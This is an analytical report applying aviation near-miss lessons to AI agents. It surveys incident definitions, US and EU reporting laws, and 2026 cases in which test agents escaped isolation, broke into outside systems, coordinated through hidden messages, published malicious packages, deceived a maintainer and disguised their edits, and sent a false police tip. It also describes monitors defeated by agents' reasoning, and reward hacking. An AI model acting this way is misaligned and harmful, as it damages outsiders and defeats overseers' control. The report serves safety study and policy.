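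A warning is more likely to lead to action if one person with the power to fix the problem is responsible for doing so. A near miss in August 2026 shows what can happen otherwise. The crew of the president's helicopter must call the tower three minutes before taking off near the airport, so that controllers can stop departures. On 30 July, controllers told the helicopter squadron that they had not been receiving these calls, and the squadron said the radio had been "spotty". They agreed that crews would try other ways to pass on the message. Nobody seems to have filed a trouble report, according to Airways Magazine. Five days later the calls failed again, the backup failed too, and an airliner took off as the helicopter was climbing. FAA technicians then found that the radio site had no clear line to the helicopter's temporary pad, and moved the radios to the top of the tower.

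This case and that of the operator that changed its procedures after learning about its encounters suggest that it helps to give a warning to someone who can act on it. But these are only two cases, and an operator that responds to such news may already have been unusually careful.

A threshold set in advance is an agreed level at which somebody must act, such as two encounters within 500 feet at one place in a month. The rover experiment gives some indirect support for setting thresholds this way. If near misses make people more comfortable with a risk they still estimate correctly, they should decide what risk is acceptable before the near misses happen. But an organisation can waive its own threshold. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches after serious O-ring damage in 1985, then waived it flight after flight. A threshold probably needs someone outside the project to approve each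 exception.

The threshold for examining an encounter also has to be high enough to keep the number of cases manageable. With a limit of one nautical mile and 400 feet, somebody at Reagan National would have had to examine 13 encounters a day, compared with two a month under the narrower definition. Homendy cited research that classed 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive as nuisance alerts, and warned that so many false alarms can dull the response to a real one. The alert that sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision was at least the fifth in 18 minutes.

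The third safeguard is a duty to reply. ASRS cannot demand an answer to its alerts, and the working group never got an explanation. The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to act, but the FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations, and the NTSB publishes and grades the answers. A reply makes a refusal visible and lets others challenge the reasons. It may also keep reports coming, since research Homendy cited found that some pilots don't report because they doubt anything will change.

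There is less evidence that replies lead to action. The NTSB had been pressing for cockpit traffic displays since 2008, and the FAA replied more than once that it would not require them. In March 2025, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 while runway 33 was in use, and the Transportation Secretary accepted within hours (Michigan Public, *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision*, 2025). The tower's controllers had been asking for much the same thing for years, but the NTSB is a federal investigator and made its request after a midair collision had killed 67 people.

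## What counts as a near miss in an AI system, and who must report it?

Air traffic staff can measure how many feet separated two aircraft, even if they disagree about the danger. Nobody has a comparable measure for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with limited supervision. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Current definitions differ on what is probably the most common kind of near miss, in which an agent tries something forbidden and a safeguard stops it.

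### One blocked attempt

In a hypothetical case, a company tests an agent by asking it to repair a program on an isolated machine. The instructions forbid any contact with outside systems. The agent finds a password in an old file, works out that it opens a supplier's server, and tries to log in to fetch a missing component. A gateway that checks outgoing traffic blocks the connection, and the supplier never notices.

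The most detailed definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an occurrence that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

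Two careful companies could classify the blocked login differently. One could call it a control near-miss because the gateway stopped it. The other could call it a control incident, because the definition covers policies as well as controls and the agent had already broken an explicit policy when it tried the password. Nobody could therefore safely compare the two companies' totals. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave further work on severity for later.

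An aviation near miss comes close to causing harm, whereas what the agencies call a control near-miss comes close to a loss of control, which may itself harm nobody. If the agent had logged in, looked around the supplier's server and left, that would have been a control incident. It would also have been a near miss in the ordinary sense, provided it could have led to serious harm. A comparison with aviation therefore needs to include both control incidents and control near-misses.

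Whether the action counts as a control incident also depends on why the agent took it. Suppose the agent had read a web page where an attacker had hidden an order to log in, a trick called prompt injection. The agencies would treat the action as instructed and would not count it. This distinction makes sense for finding failure mechanisms, since resisting attackers and restraining an agent that acts unprompted need different remedies. But a count of control incidents would leave out some of the danger to the supplier.

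The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler division in 2024. An AI incident leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The blocked login is a hazard, and so is a hole in the gateway that no agent has found. Under this division, United's early descent at Dulles in 1974 and the misleading chart would both be hazards.

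The public AI Incident Database separates incidents from issues. Incidents are events involving alleged harm or "near harm", while issues are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The database's editors could accept the blocked login as an incident, but they would probably never hear of it because they rely on public submissions. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the logs.

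| Definition | The gateway blocks the login | The agent logs in but does no harm | The gateway has a hole that no agent has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control near-miss, arguably a control incident | Control incident | Probably neither |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard, unless it violated someone's rights | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident, if harm was near | Incident, if harm was near | Issue |
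| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Near miss | Hazard |

Counting every blocked action as a near miss would also produce far too many reports. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 1,000 is blocked, it has 1,000 blocked attempts to examine every day, most of them trivial, such as trying to open the wrong folder. The developer might do better to estimate, as nuclear analysts do, how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. An attempt that only the gateway could have stopped deserves a report much more than one that four other safeguards would also have caught.

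### What the laws require

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of its limits. Existing duties come from states and the European Union.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
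| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office:

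- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

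Only the item on deception can cover a near miss, and it would not cover the blocked login. The agent broke a rule but deceived nobody, and one attempt to fetch a component hardly shows a higher risk of mass death. If the agent had disguised its traffic to get past the gateway, the company would have had to decide whether the risk was materially higher, and outsiders might never have learned about that decision.

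The threshold also excludes much more serious events. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

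New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California, so their shorter deadlines will not make more near misses reportable. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. It covered a frontier model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The blocked login might have come closer to counting under that version, but later amendments brought the law into line with California's.

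The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes the blocked login and arguably even the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

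OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The office may well have been right, but other companies could conclude that not reporting an event is safer when the law is unclear.

Deadlines that start at discovery have another weakness, because a developer that watches its agents less closely discovers less. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, which is fairly quick counted from discovery but slow counted from the event.

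FRONTIER, a congressional bill from the summer of 2026, combines incident reporting with independent audits and would override state law on three specific functions, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

### The federal process under design

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027.

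Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is to build the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The three agencies published their definitions the next day, along with the channels companies can use to report near-misses as well as incidents to them.

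The rest of the system is unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. Ten days later, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). In December, six companies agreed to dates for forming safety teams, hiring auditors and setting internal standards, but none of the dates in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) concerns incident reporting. A US developer can therefore tell the government about a near miss, but has no federal duty to do so.

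### Proposals to copy aviation

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive near-miss reporting system for AI, modelled on aviation's. Shrishak argued that existing collections of AI incidents depend on media reports, from which readers cannot learn how someone stopped an event from becoming serious.

GovAI's brief goes further and would make near-miss reporting compulsory. Most of its seven recommendations have precedents, though only one comes from ASRS.

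| GovAI's recommendation | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | US nuclear plants' compulsory reports |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | None close |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The NTSB |
| Make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent | Aircraft registration |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Flight recorders |
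| Pilot "safe harbours" (legal protection) for candid, early reports | The FAA's waiver for ASRS reporters |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | The NTSB's published recommendations and replies |

The second recommendation may matter most for near misses. The blocked login happened during a test, before the company had released anything, and the breach of Hugging Face also began in a test. A reporting system that covered only released products would miss both.

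Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that reporting systems rarely both promote learning and hold companies accountable, because the two goals require opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each, much as aviation has with ASRS and the FAA.

GovAI's package combines both purposes, so a lot depends on who runs each part. Compulsory reporting seems to work for nuclear plants largely because of the NRC's resident inspectors and penalties. Without similar oversight, a developer could leave a blocked login out of its reports with little risk of being found out.

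Wei and Heim also show that reporting can be nearly complete. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Hospital staff reported a far smaller share of the harm to their patients. A bird strike often leaves a mark, several people may notice it, and nobody is to blame. More than ten reporting systems contributed to the FAA's records. This is a reason to collect AI reports from the owners of systems that agents try to enter, as well as from developers.

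### Who would play the pilot's part?

An ASRS report comes from a person who made or saw a mistake, can explain it and holds a licence they could lose. No single party in AI meets all three conditions. The agent took the action, but it has no licence and its explanation may be unreliable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, a common training method, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

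The engineer who ran the test is the closest equivalent. Engineers need protection mainly from their employers, who can dismiss them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The FAA's waiver does not protect against either. Whistleblower laws help, but they mostly protect people who report someone else's wrongdoing, and an engineer who misconfigured the gateway would be reporting their own mistake.

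Near-miss reporting for AI can depend less on people's memory and honesty than ASRS does, because a developer can record everything an agent does. The blocked login would appear in the gateway's log whether or not the engineer mentioned it. But the log would not show why the engineer left a working password on the machine, which is the kind of detail that makes pilots' reports valuable.

### Which body could be neutral?

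ASRS depends on a host that cannot punish pilots. For AI, NIST comes closest, since it does research and writes standards. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Developers may therefore distrust his reporting process, much as pilots distrusted the FAA's in 1975.

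An industry body would avoid that problem, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it to pass on embarrassing reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. When Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the agreement, it was unclear how much they had used it. Another industry scheme, SAFE, sends reports to the alliance itself and offers companies no formal protection, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*.

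NASA could host the reporting system, since it already processes close call reports for railroads. It would need analysts who understand AI agents as well as its retired pilots understand aircraft. Most people with that knowledge probably work for the developers or might want to work for them.

### What would immunity waive?

A safe harbour from penalties gives AI developers only a weak reason to report, because they face hardly any penalties, far fewer than pilots do. The main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that there is no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. A safe harbour would be more attractive if legislators first made developers liable for what their agents do.

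*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the policy institute IAPS, includes an incentive that does not depend on penalties. Developers would pay money in advance and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Someone would still have to judge good faith, which is hard to do when a developer leaves a near miss unreported.

The conditions of the FAA's waiver would need rewriting too. It is hard to say whether the blocked login was inadvertent, since nobody told the agent to log in but the company deliberately tested it with a single gateway. Under the five-year condition, a company that runs a million agent tasks a day could lose its protection within hours. A fairer rule might withhold protection when a company repeats a failure it has already reported but not fixed.

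### Can a few companies stay anonymous?

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only six companies signed the White House's accord on AI. If a report were equally likely to have come from any of them, a rival would have a one-in-six chance of guessing the source. If one detail, such as the tool the agent was using, ruled out four of the companies, the chance would rise to one in two. Removing that detail might also remove the explanation of how the failure happened.

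A reporting system for AI could instead name the company and protect only the engineer, much as the railroad system protects workers. Companies might accept this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already published reports on their own agents' breakouts. But a testing team may have only five members, so colleagues could easily guess who wrote a report. Holding reports back for a while, as NASA does for railroads, would help a little.

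### Liability and secrecy

Hoefer's more basic objection is that the best reports are also the most dangerous to the company. A candid report on the blocked login would explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. If another agent later got into the same supplier's system, the supplier's lawyers would want that report. A company's own lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

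Reynard's distinction between two kinds of immunity offers a partial reply. Under use immunity, the supplier could not use the report in court but could still sue using its own logs and witnesses. Transactional immunity would remove the supplier's claim altogether, which is much harder to justify. For a true near miss, the choice hardly matters because nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. Protection could therefore be generous for blocked attempts and end when an agent harms an outsider, much as the FAA's waiver does not cover accidents. The hard cases are intrusions that do no visible damage, because the server's owner may still have to pay for an investigation to confirm that there was none.

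A federal agency can promise not to use a report in its own enforcement, but it would normally take legislation to bind state prosecutors and private plaintiffs. It is also unclear whether the task force's plans would protect AI developers. Reuters described options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says the protection would also cover AI companies for 12 months, but Reuters is probably more reliable.

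Developers can also object that reports would expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. The usual reply is to share different amounts of detail with different people. The host could see the whole report, other developers could learn how the failure happened, and the public could read a summary once the company had fixed the problem. The industry accepts part of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors".

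Choosing those actors is difficult because many people who run agents are not frontier developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and Matias and Zhang point out that its developer then struggles to observe incidents. They want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model. If only the largest companies received the details of the blocked login, a hospital running a downloaded model behind the same kind of gateway would not learn of the danger, just as TWA's pilots did not learn of United's descent.

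## What have near misses and minor incidents revealed about AI agents?

The blocked login is an invented example, but during tests in 2026, several real agents broke into companies' systems and submitted false information to government websites. Most of these events did at least a little harm, so they were not near misses in the strict sense. They are still useful for studying near misses because the investigators had detailed logs of the agents' actions and could put the same model back into the same situation to see whether it would do the same thing again.

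### Break-ins that did some harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's August technical report, some of them reached the internet and looked for the answers to the exercises. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

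Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its network.

OpenAI had already had several warnings. On 8 May an agent in training needed files it could not reach for a task. It tried to get onto the internet and failed, which was a true near miss. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Then the agents overloaded the store, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

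OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again. The repairs failed because the agents could look for another flaw, and they soon found a new way to pass notes. The managers handling the response did not yet understand how important the message board was. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

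When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth became known in August.

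All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The same outside partner built all the exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left it connected. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published on 9 September, describes what happened next.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the agent did | Harm |
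|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly nothing, apart from the connection | Published malicious software in a public repository that programmers install code from | 15 outside systems installed it, and the agent got into a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent could not find the hidden text | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
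| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Attacked other organisations' machines nearby on the network | It got into one outside system and downloaded files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Attacked an outside system | It changed settings and read one person's personal information |

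The Mythos 5 incident was also a near miss for a more serious one. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. The repository removed the package in less than an hour. If an ordinary business had installed it before then, the agent might have gained access to that business's systems too.

### Attempts that someone stopped

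An event at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was closer to a classic near miss. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

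AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. It found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect on outsiders. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempt. An ASRS analyst would probably have recorded the maintainer's refusal as the "recovery" factor.

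Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious events. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page, about an unsolved homicide, had a form for tips. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the agent not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police system treated the message as spam, and no detective received it.

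Agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, after practice environments failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic discovered the problem (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*).

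The false tip was a near miss, since it could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The visa forms probably were not, because the most likely harm was some wasted clerical time. In both cases, the last barrier to harm was a government office that did not know it was part of an AI test. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

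### Searching the logs

The fourth Claude incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it because the company did not realise that the runs involved had internet access. Staff found the runs while collecting logs for METR, an AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million logs for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

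Such a search can find events that nobody reported, including ones the victims didn't notice, if the developer kept the logs. Two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the break-ins, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

The January log resembles United's report of its early descent, except that nobody had read the log. The agent had reached the internet by the same route that the research model used months later. If someone had read the log in February, they could have had that route closed and might also have found the wrong setting that caused the other incidents.

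A search can still miss events if the reviewer trusts the agent's account. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the log, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions with this reasoning included, and about 50% with it removed. The same reasoning defeated two barriers, the model's own caution and the monitor, much as the misleading water level did at Davis-Besse.

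People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had appeared to think its targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

### Wrong settings and reckless agents

Not everyone outside Anthropic has accepted its change of view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the "evaluation supply chain" more than the models, because one partner built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

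But internet access alone rarely led to a break-in. The three incidents in the first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other agents probably had a solvable exercise and no reason to look elsewhere, and some may never have found the connection. These incidents could not have happened without the wrong setting, but it does not explain why these particular agents attacked outsiders.

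AISI's exercise allows a better comparison, because all seven models had internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single bad run may have led to several others. The agents at OpenAI shared what they found in much the same way. Counting such runs as separate events would exaggerate how often an agent starts misbehaving on its own and understate how far one agent's discovery can spread.

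| Event | Faults in the surroundings | What the agents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Flaws in the software store, exercises with no solution, and a decision to continue after an alert | They looked for answers instead of solving the exercises, kept trying for days, and acted on one another's messages |
| Four Claude incidents | A wrong network setting and, in one case, a broken command for giving up | They explained away signs that a system was real, or assumed they had permission |
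| AISI exercise | Open internet access, some faulty instructions, and no live monitoring designed for the test | They kept trying and deceived people |
| False police tip | Instructions that did not rule out forms | The agent invented a sighting |
| Visa forms | Practice environments that did not load | The agents used the real website |

Anthropic identified two tendencies in its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. The other is recklessness, in which it continues even when this could do harm.

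To test for bias, researchers showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the log. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but seldom did so once it was committed to its plan.

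Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched and the agent could reach it. Helping models tell real systems from simulated ones would not have been enough to prevent that attack.

### Running the same event again

Researchers can estimate how much a detail matters in an agent's incident by cutting the log at a chosen moment, changing only that detail, and letting the model continue from there many times. After the crash of Flight 514, the NTSB could not run a similar test by putting the captain back in the cockpit with a clearer chart to see whether he would still descend. Anthropic ran such tests for three of the four incidents.

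| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added strong hints that the system was real | It said the system might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that the system was on the public internet | It never uploaded the malicious package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
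| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It continued to use the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It continued in 23%, almost always only to read information |
| Research model | Nothing, starting where it had originally stopped its attack | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |

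These results are more informative than the logs alone. Opus 4.7's behavior changed with evidence about what was permitted, but not with evidence about what was real. A reminder worked well for Mythos 5 but lost much of its effect after a few more actions, so a single warning at the start of a long task may not be enough.

The research model's result is a warning that a near miss can mislead investigators. In the original run, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. An investigator with only the log might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop when it recognised a real victim. The reruns suggest that stopping at that point was mostly luck. However, a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, and Anthropic does not know how long the attack would have lasted if the model had not stopped then.

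Anthropic also built new simulated exercises that had no permitted solution and ran each model on them 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Each figure has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so Mythos 5 was clearly worse, but the gap between the newer models is too small to tell which was better.

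An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't predict how often the models will do harm in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. A model might be more careful with a real system, though the original incidents show that it might also mistake a real system for a simulated one.

A forecast would also require knowing how often agents meet such situations, and Anthropic does not know this. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of them. A million tasks will produce about 30 harmful runs if one task in 10,000 creates such a situation, but only 0.3 on average if one in a million does. Reruns can help estimate how likely an agent is to go on to do harm once it is in a dangerous situation, but not how often such situations arise.

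Researchers can also use the logs to test barriers that were missing at the time, much as nuclear analysts ask whether a plant's remaining safeguards would have worked. A filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can block risky actions. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Such barriers would probably have made these events much less likely in ordinary use, but the filter's poor result with the research model shows that some attacks can look like permitted work.

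### How close do the reports come to a mechanism?

Several of these events began when an agent could not finish its task by permitted means. The agent at OpenAI in May could not reach its files, the research model lost its target, and the practice environments for the visa forms did not load. These cases suggest that an agent may look for a solution elsewhere when it is stuck, has a way out and has no accepted way to give up.

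Anthropic tested part of this idea by telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. When researchers restarted the run just after the target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it later, while the model was already working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. The test comes close to describing a failure mechanism, because it identifies a condition, shows what happens without it, and suggests an easy remedy. The early version of Opus 4.6 provides similar evidence, since it tried and failed to give up eight times before the run ended.

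But the idea does not explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions led agents to conclude, wrongly, that there was no permitted solution. In others, agents had the information they needed to solve the exercise properly but still took unauthorised actions.

Biased reasoning is not a complete explanation either. On Anthropic's ten-point scale, where higher scores mean more bias, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Opus 4.6 more than 4.5. Yet Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the simulated exercises, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more dangerous, perhaps greater recklessness or more skill at finding ways out.

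Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training and found no single root cause of the problem, but its choice of which version to release probably contributed. The company had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable. The company's safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two, within the usual variation. When researchers later went back to a halfway point in training and added more of these tasks, the resulting model's average bias score was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

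OpenAI's explanation is less developed. OpenAI attributes the behavior to a rare combination of impossible exercises, persistence over long tasks and messages from other agents. It describes the search for answers as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not report how the agents would have behaved with each factor removed in turn.

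An experiment by Anthropic offers some support for the role of reward hacking. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in and ran eight of its ordinary models in it. None of them carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. That makes cheating during training a likely cause, although the experiment used Claude models and the real break-in involved OpenAI's.

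None of the tendencies was entirely new to Anthropic. It had already reported that one model talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation and that another searched a computer for users' passwords. But its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether a system was real, and they gave no warning of anything as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has now added such an exercise to those tests, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

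## Which AI failures might come without near misses?

The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 gave investigators plenty of small failures to study. People disagree about whether small failures will also come before the most dangerous ones. If they don't, a reporting system for AI near misses could work perfectly and still give no warning of the most dangerous failures.

### The continuity hypothesis

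Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policy changes. Their continuity hypothesis is that AI's dangers will grow gradually, so people will see small versions of a problem before large ones.

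Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that the summer's events support this. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm", and they were bad at hiding it. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that AI control, meaning methods that keep an agent from doing damage whatever its aims, can keep pace with more capable agents if companies invest in it. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their assumption that control is enough without alignment, which means giving AI systems the right aims.

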